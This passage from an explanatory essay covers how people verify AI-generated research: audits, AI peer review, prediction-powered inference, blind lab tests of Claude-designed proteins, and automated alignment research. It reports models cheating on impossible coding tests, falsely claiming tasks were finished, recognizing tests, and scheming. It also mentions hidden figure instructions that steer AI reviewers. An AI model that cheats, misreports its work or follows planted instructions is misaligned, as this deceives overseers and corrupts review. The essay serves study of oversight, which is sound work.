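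Interpretation was the weakest part of the agents' work. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a result that was not statistically significant as proof of no effect. Suppose the chemist heats five compounds with F and five without, and four with F survive but only three without. The difference is not significant, but a test of ten compounds could easily miss a large effect of F. The mistake is in the inference, so an agent that recomputes the numbers will confirm them and may not question the conclusion. Agents also mistook faults in their computer systems for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

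The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale, and slightly lower for novelty and significance. But the scores came from two Gemini models that read only the text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

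The novelty gap looked much larger in a comparison of papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies.

### When people had to check the checker

People also use AI systems to look for errors in human research. In November 2026, Casey Handmer claimed in a post that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of these were the AI's own errors.

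According to the post, the project had audited 50,000 papers. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, points out that nearly all of them got only a shallow screening for things such as retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 major errors came from 659 papers that the AI examined in detail, an average of more than one per paper. Many of these papers were among the most cited in the field. The AI's standard for a major error was probably too low, though the papers may be that bad.

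Durrett asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper that compared simulated galaxies with real ones. Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but he thought the paper had evidence for this and was not in error. He said the AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration method that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

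Torrey's judgment is good evidence about the claims he examined, but he examined too few to estimate what share of the 872 is wrong, and they were not a random sample. Some of the 872 may well be real. Specialists could estimate the share that is wrong to within about 14 percentage points by judging 50 claims chosen at random, but this would take up the time of experts whom the AI was supposed to help.

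*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) recounts another audit, this one of work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their research on inequality. An anonymous author had two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, try to replicate their analyses, and had a third agent check the results. The author reported several problems, and the economist Tyler Cowen publicized the audit in late October, shortly before the American midterm elections. Zucman called this a hit job and replied that researchers had scrutinized the work for years and that its code and data were public.

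The audit's own code and data were not public. Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication, said this was enough reason to ignore the audit, because replications must be replicable too. That seems right. The agreement of three agents is weak evidence, since models tend to make the same mistakes. If the author had published a script that reproduced one of the alleged errors from the public data, any economist could have run it and settled whether the error was there.

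Pielke says that checking published research has become much easier. Alleging an error has become much easier too, but in both disputes people still had to work slowly to find out whether the allegations were true. Kelkar, who works at the same university as Saez and Zucman, expects easier audits to help when researchers cooperate, but fears an endless exchange of papers and replications when they are trying to discredit one another.

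*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez checked them himself and found that all five were real. One was in a paper of his own, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. The mathematical objections in Zubeldia and colleagues' test were right much less often, although five cases are very few. Castillo-Ramirez also chose papers in areas that interested him, so he was well placed to recognize a false alarm.

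A counterexample is particularly easy to verify, because a reader can work through one case and see that the theorem fails. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes an AI search for counterexamples in 793 mathematics preprints. The search found problems that required reworking a central claim in about 6% of the preprints posted before August 2026 and 1.5% of those posted in August and September. The 1.5% is two papers out of 137. The share with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

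One likely reason is that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. If so, the literature has probably improved, but by less than these figures suggest. Authors who check their drafts with AI will remove the mistakes it can find, so a later search with a similar model will find fewer, even if the mistakes that such models overlook are as common as before.

### AI reviews at conferences and journals

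The largest use of AI in peer review so far was at AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence. The organizers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The label and the human reviews both matter because they let people know which review came from AI and compare it with the others.

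Economics is moving in the same direction. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with the company Refine.ink to add its AI assessments to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink caught 57 of the 100 planted errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 caught up to 71 for 30 cents. But Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, so it is more useful as an additional reviewer than as the only one.

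King and Worthington argue that AI reviews are now better than human ones. They compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored better on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were by AI, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. A thorough and helpful review can still miss the mistake that makes the paper wrong, so an editor's rating of a review doesn't measure the same thing as a count of the planted errors it catches.

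AI reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. *No. 032* of The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarizes a preprint that found a sixfold difference between models' recommendations on the same papers. A journal that switches models could therefore change its standards without meaning to.

Authors can also influence the verdict. In the later issue, Torres mentions cases, reported by Retraction Watch, of published figures with hidden instructions that could steer AI reviewers towards a favourable review. An editor who reads only the review may not notice anything odd. Rerunning the review without the figures would be a simple way to check whether the praise depended on them, but the reviewer would then miss any real errors in the figures.

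## Checks that bring in evidence from outside the system

Reviewers can find an error that is visible in a paper, its code or its sources, but nearly all of them will miss a consistent error in the measurements. Finding that kind of error takes outside evidence, which is usually slow and expensive to collect. People can rarely collect it for every claim, so the usefulness of these checks depends largely on how much people can learn about all the claims by checking a few.

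### How much a random sample can show

Suppose the AI laboratory's table has grown to 10,000 compounds, and the chemist wants to know how many entries are wrong. She picks 59 at random, heats a fresh sample of each in her own furnace, and finds that all 59 are right. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong.

If 5% of the entries were wrong, each random pick would have a 95% chance of being correct. The chance of 59 correct picks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and a higher error rate would make such a run even less likely. To lower the limit to 1%, she needs 299 correct picks in a row. Dividing 3 by the number of correct picks gives roughly the right limit. The size of the table hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 correct picks give about the same limit for a million entries as for 10,000. If one of the 59 entries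 is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%.

The chemist has to draw the sample herself, using random numbers that the system does not control. If the system suggests which entries to check, it may suggest those it rates as most certain, even without any intent to mislead. She should also save its final answers before she draws the sample, because otherwise it could put more effort into the entries she will test. If her own test would miss half of the wrong entries, 59 clean results rule out only error rates of 10% or more.

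Checking the entries in a table cannot reveal what the system left out, such as the 20 failures that may be missing from the original heat report. To find omissions, the chemist would do better to sample compounds from the furnace's log and look for each one in the table. If the log lists 60 compounds and the table omits 20 of them, seven random picks from the log have a 95% chance of including at least one that the table omits.

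A low error rate is also not enough when an argument needs every premise to be true, as the argument from the forty results to a rule about *every* compound with F does. If exactly one of the forty entries were wrong, she would have to check 38 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random audits are much better suited to claims about rates in long lists than to rules without exceptions.

### Correcting the AI's labels

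Even if an audit finds many errors, the AI's data can still be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct an estimate based on a large number of AI labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that the basic formula for an average is the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976:

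estimate = average AI label over all items + average of (human label − AI label) over the checked items

The last term measures how far off the AI's labels are on average, and the formula shifts the estimate by that amount.

Suppose the laboratory has photographed 10,000 heated samples and an AI has labelled 62% of them "survived". The chemist's team picks 400 samples at random and examines them directly, without seeing the AI's labels. The AI had labelled 240 of the 400, or 60%, as survivors. The team finds that 40 of these had decomposed and that 8 samples the AI had labelled as decomposed had survived, so the correct count is 208, or 52%. The AI's figure was 8 percentage points too high for the checked samples, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 62 − 8, or 54%.

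To calculate the margin of error, the team divides the variance of the differences by the number of checked items and adds the variance of the AI's labels divided by the number of all items. The sum is 0.1136/400 + 0.2356/10,000, or about 0.00031. Its square root is 0.0175, and multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% interval gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
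|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 62% | 1.0 |
| 400 human labels alone | 52% | 4.9 |
| Both, with the correction | 54% | 3.4 |

The margin for the AI labels alone accounts for chance in which samples the laboratory photographed but not for the AI's mistakes, so the narrowest interval in the table is the misleading one. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that treating predictions as real data gives valid results only under very strong and unrealistic assumptions, whereas the 2023 method gives intervals that can be trusted.

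With human labels alone, the team would need about 800 to get the margin down to 3.4 points. The correction halves that number because the team and the AI agreed on 352 of the 400 samples, so the differences between their labels vary much less than the labels themselves. For a margin of 2 points, the team would need about 1,400 human labels with the correction and 2,400 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies and warns that researchers who treat AI labels as if they were human ones will collect too few.

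A later version of the method adjusts how much the AI's labels count. Both versions start from the human average of 52%. The AI called 62% of all samples survivors but only 60% of the checked ones, so the checked samples probably contain slightly too few survivors. The original method adds the full 2-point difference to the human average, while the later one first multiplies it by a factor, λ. In this example the best λ is a little under 0.8, which gives an estimate of 53.6% with a margin of 3.2 points. If the AI's labels were worthless, the best λ would be close to zero, and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the team's own 400 labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI's labels are biased.

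### When the correction goes wrong

The method works even when the AI is inaccurate, provided the team chooses the items it checks at random from the same population as the rest. If the team checks 400 oxides but the AI has labelled 10,000 sulphides, the correction measures the AI's errors on the wrong materials, just as calibration on familiar compounds may not carry over to new ones.

The AI also must not have learned from the checked items. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the AI made its predictions independently of the data used for the correction. An AI trained on the team's 400 labels would do better on those samples than on the others, so the correction would be too small. Mozer mentions a variant that handles this problem by splitting the data.

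People must also choose their labels independently of the AI's. Suppose the team sees the AI's labels first and accepts half of its mistakes. This would not be surprising, given how often people in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted wrong answers. The team would then record 20 false positives and 4 false negatives, and its estimate would be 58%, with a margin of 2.6 points. That estimate would look more precise than before despite being further from the truth.

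Mozer shows that a single correction for all items can't fix a comparison between groups if the AI's errors differ between them, and that collecting more human labels doesn't help. Suppose half of the compounds contain F, and the survival rate is 50% with or without it. An AI that associates F with heat resistance labels 60% of the compounds with F as survivors, and 50% of the others. The AI is 5 points too high on average, so the correction lowers both figures by 5 points, to 55% and 45%. F still appears to raise survival by 10 points, although it makes no difference. The team can avoid this by correcting each group separately, as long as it checks enough compounds from each.

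The usual margin is also unreliable when there are very few disagreements. If the team checks 59 samples and agrees with the AI on all of them, the formula gives a correction of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The audit calculation is more sensible because it shows that the AI may still be wrong about up to 5% of the samples.

At best, the team learns how many of the 10,000 samples survived, but not whether the AI is right about a particular one. The correction also covers only the errors that people can see. If the furnace never reached the temperature in the log, the team would label all 400 samples correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about heat resistance.

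### Designs that two outside laboratories tested

Someone has to make a new protein or compound before anyone can label it, and the result is more convincing if that person does not know what the AI expected. Anthropic's test of Claude's protein binders came close to such a blind test.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed 1,320 proteins against the 15 targets that gave usable data, and 354 of the designs (about 27%) bound. When the models worked on all the targets in one session, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs bound.

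According to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Anthropic sent the designs to Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience in shuffled order, without revealing which model had made them or how Claude had ranked them, and neither laboratory saw the other's data. Adaptyv made the proteins without using cells, fixed each one to a sensor and passed the target over it at five concentrations. Twist made the designs in human cells, attached to part of an antibody. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company completed its share of the work, 1,260 designs, in less than three weeks. The laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured, compared with about 62% expected by chance.

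Claude still had a part in the final count, because it did the labelling that combined the two laboratories' results. Adaptyv's measurements alone gave 336 binders. The combined labelling removed one and added 19, mostly based on Twist's data, for a total of 354. Adaptyv's own account also gives 354, but this is not a second, independent count. The difference is small (25.5% of the designs versus 26.8%), and Anthropic has released the raw measurements, so anyone can redo the labelling.

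The comparison with other designers is less certain. Anthropic cites a typical success rate of 10% to 15%, but success depends heavily on the target. For the immune receptor TREM2, 72 of Claude's 90 designs bound, while none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein did. RBX1 allows a closer comparison because Adaptyv had already tested entries from an open competition. For that target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of the 245 competition entries. However, the competition's results were on Claude's reading list, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that Claude did better than an expert could with the same tools and budget.

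The test showed whether these proteins bind to these targets in a laboratory. Nobody checked whether the proteins have the shapes Claude predicted or do anything useful once they bind, and Adaptyv describes binding as only the first step towards a drug.

The failures are the best evidence that the laboratories were needed. Claude ranked its designs mainly by scores from structure-prediction models, and the ranking was useful, since 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same rankings. But the scores were little help in predicting which targets would fail. The median scores were between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three least successful targets, where 4 of 210 designs bound, and 0.72 for two targets where 73 of 180 bound. Someone who reasoned from the scores alone would have expected the campaign to do almost as well on maltose-binding protein as on those two.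 A faulty test probably doesn't explain the failure on that protein, because a known binder did attach to it in Adaptyv's laboratory.

### New data or the same data again

Anthropic also reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw files on one chemical sample. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. The close match is good evidence that Claude read the files correctly, but both figures came from the same files, so a contaminated instrument would have affected them equally.

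The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a result holds up with new data (replication) from testing whether it holds up when someone analyses the same data in another reasonable way (robustness). A-Lab's re-analysis of its original X-ray patterns tested robustness, which is why it left some of the disputes open.

The Center's benchmark for AI agents that replicate studies requires the agents to write down their plan before they run the analysis, a rule borrowed from human research. It also includes studies that do not replicate, so an agent that always confirms the original result will get those wrong. Before heating X, the chemist could likewise write down the temperature, the purity she requires and what will count as decomposition. It would then be harder for her or the system to blame an impure sample afterwards.

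### What a record of the work adds

Tracing a claim through a well-kept record may take minutes, while a new experiment can take weeks. The test of *DiscoveryAgent*, the research system with audit agents, gives some idea of how much a good record helps.

In the test with corrupted claims, the researchers altered 25 of the 50 claims they took from each system's work on classifying stars. The best auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full trace and 0.27 without it. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67.

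The auditors' success also depended on how easy the trace was to search. One altered claim from Kosmos gave the share of data available in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another output for the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, which fits Litvak's finding that deletions are especially hard to catch.

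In a small trial, eight human reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 errors on average, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The audit agent also helped with a mistake nobody had planted, when DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round, so the team could go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work.

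The planted errors were all mismatches between a report and its record, and the record was right. A provenance record cannot show whether a measurement was accurate, because it would look the same either way. Yin and colleagues likewise describe the claim records they propose as "not a guarantee of truth" but a stable reference point for review. A reviewer could use such records to find every final claim that has no evidence attached, or every accepted result that no independent evaluator has judged, and spend her time on those.

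An auditor can do more if it looks beyond the record. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI system that chose and worked on an open problem on 26 October 2026 without human help. The problem was to find the largest set of 16-bit strings in which each string remains identifiable after losing any two of its bits. The agent that chose the problem cited a 2026 paper in which the largest known set had 215 strings. A second agent, whose job was to find faults, found a public leaderboard online with sets of 216 to 223 strings. It downloaded the largest set and confirmed that it was valid.

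Ganesan writes that without this audit, the system would have rediscovered a public result and reported it as a new record. Instead, it searched for a set of 224, found none, and reported a tie. The leaderboard was outside evidence even though an AI agent fetched it, because other people had published it and anyone can test the 223 strings. The audit and its repeat cost $1.90 of the run's $9.86.

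In a second run the same day, which aimed to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, the agent that set up the scoring reversed the scale, so worse solutions scored higher. The system checked that the scoring program measured solutions correctly, but not that it ranked them in the right order. The auditor assumed that the scale ran as intended. An independent checker confirmed that the final solution sorted its inputs, but it never saw the scale. The agent that wrote the report noticed that two scores disagreed but did not work out why. The error did no harm because the search did not find a better solution, which the reversed scale would have scored as worse. Ganesan's remedy is to confirm, before the search starts, that a solution already known to be better gets a higher score.

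### What to check first

If there is time for only a few checks, people should usually start with the premises that many claims share. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the furnace's thermometer is badly wrong, which would spoil all forty results. The expected loss is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 results. If there is a 5% chance that the system mislabelled one particular compound, the expected loss is only 0.05 results. If each check takes an hour, the chemist should test the thermometer first, for example by melting something with a well-known melting point. The chemist should give the same priority to the program that turns readings into the word "survived".

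Kosmos was least accurate in its synthesis statements, so an hour spent checking a generalization is more likely to turn up an error than an hour spent checking a description of the data. Claims of novelty are also worth checking early, because A-Lab made mistaken ones, Ganesan's first run nearly did, and a literature search takes far less work than an experiment.

Sometimes the easiest check is to skip the premises and test the conclusion. The chemist can make and heat X in a day, and if it survives, she no longer needs the rule to predict that it will. But if the laboratory plans to use the rule to choose 500 more compounds, she also needs to know whether the rule holds beyond X. She should then look for the compounds most likely to break it, such as Y, which she remembers charring at 200 degrees.

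She can also use the AI's confidence to choose which labels to check, as long as she corrects for that choice when she estimates the error rate. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is part of a line of research on this approach, in which people label items in several rounds and use the early rounds to decide which items to label next. Suppose she checks half of the low-confidence labels and a tenth of the high-confidence ones. To estimate the overall error rate, she has to count each error in the first group twice and each error in the second group ten times. Every label, even a high-confidence one, must have some chance of being checked, because an AI can be confidently wrong, as it was about maltose-binding protein.

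If she has time for 80 checks, she could use 59 on randomly chosen entries and 21 on shared premises and the claims she trusts least. She should keep the two sets of results separate, because she chose the 21 for looking doubtful, so their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest of the table.

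## When the hypothesis is that an AI system is safe

The chemist can test her hypothesis about compound X by heating a sample, because if she is wrong, she loses only the sample. Developers of an AI system can't do the same with their most important hypothesis, that the system will not cause serious harm. To test it directly, they would have to put the system where it could cause serious harm and see whether it did.

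Researchers rely on indirect evidence to judge whether an AI system is safe. They test whether a model answers honestly under pressure, train small models to misbehave and see which methods detect it, and look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. This work is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents already do some of this work, for instance by creating test scenarios and monitoring other models. As agents take over more of the research, people who judge a system to be safe will increasingly reason from AI-generated premises to a conclusion that nobody can safely test.

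Random audits help less here than with a table of compounds. Suppose a system does something disastrous in one answer in 100,000. A test of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet a million answers in ordinary use would almost certainly include at least one disaster. The test questions also have to resemble the real ones, and a model, unlike a compound, may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

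### Choosing premises that people find plausible

In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed having people reason from AI-generated premises. He called this "learning the prior", where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

People can train a model only on questions whose answers they can judge, but they also want answers to questions they can't judge. During training, a model that answers accurately may look the same as one that says whatever people will find convincing. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), Christiano worried that the second policy might be simpler for a network to learn, because it involves only things people can verify.

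Barnes illustrates the proposal with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photos are standing on snow, but some of those in the new photos are on grass. A network might learn that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. This rule fits the labelled photos perfectly and fails on grass. A person would find it absurd, and would much prefer the rule that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves. Christiano's method uses that preference:

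1. An AI searches for a set of background claims, *z*, with the highest possible score on log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*). The first term is how plausible a person finds *z* before seeing the data. The second adds up, over all the known cases, how probable the person would consider the correct answer *y* to case *x* if *z* were true.
2. People use the best *z* to answer a random sample of the new questions.
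3. A network learns to imitate their answers and then answers the rest.

The score comes from Bayes's theorem. The probability of *z* given the data is P(data | *z*) × P(*z*) / P(data), and P(data) is the same for every *z*, so the search can ignore it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term per case if the cases are independent. The *z* with the highest score is therefore the one a person would consider most probable after studying all the data, which may be far more than anyone could read. The search tries far more versions of *z* than people could judge, so other models learn to predict the human judgments.

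Suppose there are 20 labelled photos, and the AI proposes three background claims. (The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.)

| Background claim | P(*z*) | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like | 0.1 | 0.95 | −3.3 |
| Huskies are the dogs in photos with a white lower half | 0.0001 | 0.99 | −9.4 |
| Huskies are popular pets | 0.9 | 0.5 | −14.0 |

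The claim about popularity is very plausible but doesn't help label photos. The snow rule fits the photos best but loses because the person finds it so implausible. Its small advantage on each photo adds up, though, so it would win with 168 or more photos if every husky were still on snow. A single labelled photo of a husky on grass would cancel the advantage it had gained from about 110 others.

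If people supplied the labels, the winning claims have passed a check against answers that the AI did not produce, which the chemist's rule about F may not have done. But the known cases can't show whether the claims also hold for the new ones. To judge that, people rely on their own sense of what is plausible, which is often poor and is one reason they do experiments.

### When the premises are too many to weigh

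For difficult questions, *z* might have to contain nearly everything a large network learns from its data. Barnes doubts that text of a reasonable length could convey what a vision network has learned, and finds it even less clear how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. *z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A person could then use a detector for pointed ears without knowing how it works. But the notes could mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the labelled photos just as well. Someone would have to notice that the detector responds even to pictures with no ears, tail or fluffy coat.

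*Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes using *z* from judging it. A person may need only a small part of *z* to answer one question, just as someone checking a fact may need only one article from an encyclopaedia. But P(*z*) is the probability that all of *z* is right, and nobody can estimate that from a small part of it.

Someone who could judge every sentence would still have to combine the judgments. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) gives an example with four wordings of the claim that huskies resemble wolves. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. They are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Someone who treated them as independent would multiply and get 0.66, or about 0.00003 for a hundred such sentences. Multiplying is correct for one sentence about huskies resembling wolves and another about tomatoes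 usually being red, and the probability that both are true is 0.81.

Those cases are easy because the sentences either mean the same thing or are unrelated. A large *z* would contain many sentences that partly overlap. Adams's bound holds however the premises are related, but it guarantees nothing when there are so many uncertain premises.

Irving hopes that people could estimate the total from small groups of sentences, but is unsure how to state the assumption this requires. Comparing sentences in pairs isn't always enough. Suppose someone tosses two coins and makes three claims: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and exactly one of them landed heads. Each claim has a probability of one half, and any two have a joint probability of one quarter, as they would if the claims were independent, but the three can't all be true.

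Shah suggested a debate in which AI systems would split *z* into halves, state a probability for each half, and keep splitting wherever they disagreed until a person had to judge only one sentence. But the probability of that sentence may depend on the rest of *z*, and Irving did not see how to arrange the debate so that a person could judge it accurately.

An AI's contradictions can also go unnoticed when they occur in separate conversations. In an example Irving takes from Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. An AI could recommend the stimulus to one person and the higher wage to another, and neither would see the conflict. Similarly, a model might tell one safety team that its test scenarios are realistic and another that models easily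 recognize such scenarios. Hubinger proposes letting a rival AI point out how the first would have answered a different question, which would expose the conflict.

None of this is a working method. Barnes describes imitative generalization as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and Irving was not sure it would work.

### The argument from undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a more practical plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. Agent 0 provides evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 about Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are *not* scheming, and argue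 that the plan could still fail:

1. A safety assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
3. Reviewers will therefore miss some errors, and agents that learn from human feedback will learn to make them.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, an optimistic mistake could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds it.
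5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a dependable way to train them to.

One such task is deciding what an indirect test shows. Suppose an agent develops a training method that makes a model pass every honesty test, and concludes that the model is now honest. Even if the experiment was run properly and the scores are correct, the model may have learned to be honest only in situations like the tests, and a reviewer would not find this error by recalculating the scores.

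Another task is combining the results, which can go wrong even if each result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that all indicate Agent N+1 is not scheming and assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose that before reading the ten papers, a developer gives scheming a probability of 50%, and that each paper's results are twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose that after reading them, the developer still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case their results provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 90% of 0.1% plus 10% of 50%, or about 5%, which is some fifty times higher.

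Another hundred papers with the same assumption could not lower it below 5%. An experiment that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.6%. It makes sense to check the shared assumption first, as with the furnace's thermometer.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to see

People make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find them harder to catch in research by AI agents.

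The first is optimization pressure. Suppose a draft contains 100 arithmetic errors and 100 misinterpretations, and reviewers catch 90 of the arithmetic errors but only 10 of the misinterpretations. Of the 100 errors that remain, 90 are misinterpretations. Training an agent on the reviewers' approval repeats this selection many times, which favours the errors that reviewers don't notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Anyone who saw the file name could fix the problem in seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check it. Models can also pick up much subtler clues, such as signs of who wrote a text.

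Agents that share training data and weights will tend to make the same errors, as even models from different companies often do. Agents also produce far more research than people do, so reviewers have less time for each paper and more connections between papers to track. Finally, an argument about a system much more capable than people might use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The first four reasons already apply to some extent, while the last concerns future systems. How much they matter in practice is largely unknown, because the argument is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers' reports on their own models. When the task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on coding tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models can misreport their work. But the researchers could recognize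 the false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, and a reviewer of a difficult safety argument would lack comparable knowledge.

The fourth step of the argument is probably too strong for some failures. If a fault appears in a mild form in weaker models, people can find it there and correct it, as they do in other sciences. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They are concerned about faults that appear only in more capable systems, and about methods that stop working on those systems.

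They see two main ways to train agents for the difficult tasks, and problems with both. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will have learned from bad examples. Developers could also break a difficult judgment into easier ones. But some of the parts will still require judgment, and someone has to combine them, which raises Irving's problem again.

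If an agent chose the few most important papers, the evidence would be easier to combine, but people would depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more testable version. One agent would produce a few new studies meant to capture what a large body of research has found, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If the second agent succeeded, people could concentrate on checking the much smaller set of new studies.

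### Which safety research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. In what he calls normal science, people also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation's predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about the arguments and discuss them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record fairly strong in normal science and much weaker in conceptual research, because disagreements there tend to last.

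He places a lot of safety research in normal science. If researchers claim that a particular circuit in a network produces a false explanation, they can alter the circuit and see whether the explanation changes. They can do this in minutes, and they have better access to the network than neuroscientists have to a brain.

Carlsmith acknowledges that making the case that a system is safe is still partly conceptual. Someone has to decide what separate experiments imply about the system in circumstances nobody has tried. He and Bowkis's team therefore agree on what the main difficulty is, and differ mainly in how much they expect good experiments to help with it.

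Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental research first and use it to improve methods of evaluation. Researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on difficulty 3, which they can't grade. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach them. These experiments would show whether people can get correct answers with the help of an AI whose work they can't judge directly. They would not work if the model were deliberately misleading the researchers, so Carlsmith treats detecting scheming as especially important.

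He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating whoever produced it. If Bob tells the police a detailed and consistent story about where he was on the night of a murder, the detail is evidence for his alibi because most people could not invent it. It would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent. The consistency of a safety report likewise becomes less informative as AI systems get better at writing consistent reports, so people need to know more about the system that wrote it.

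### Ten failures that people know how to measure

AI agents have done well at research where there is a number to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

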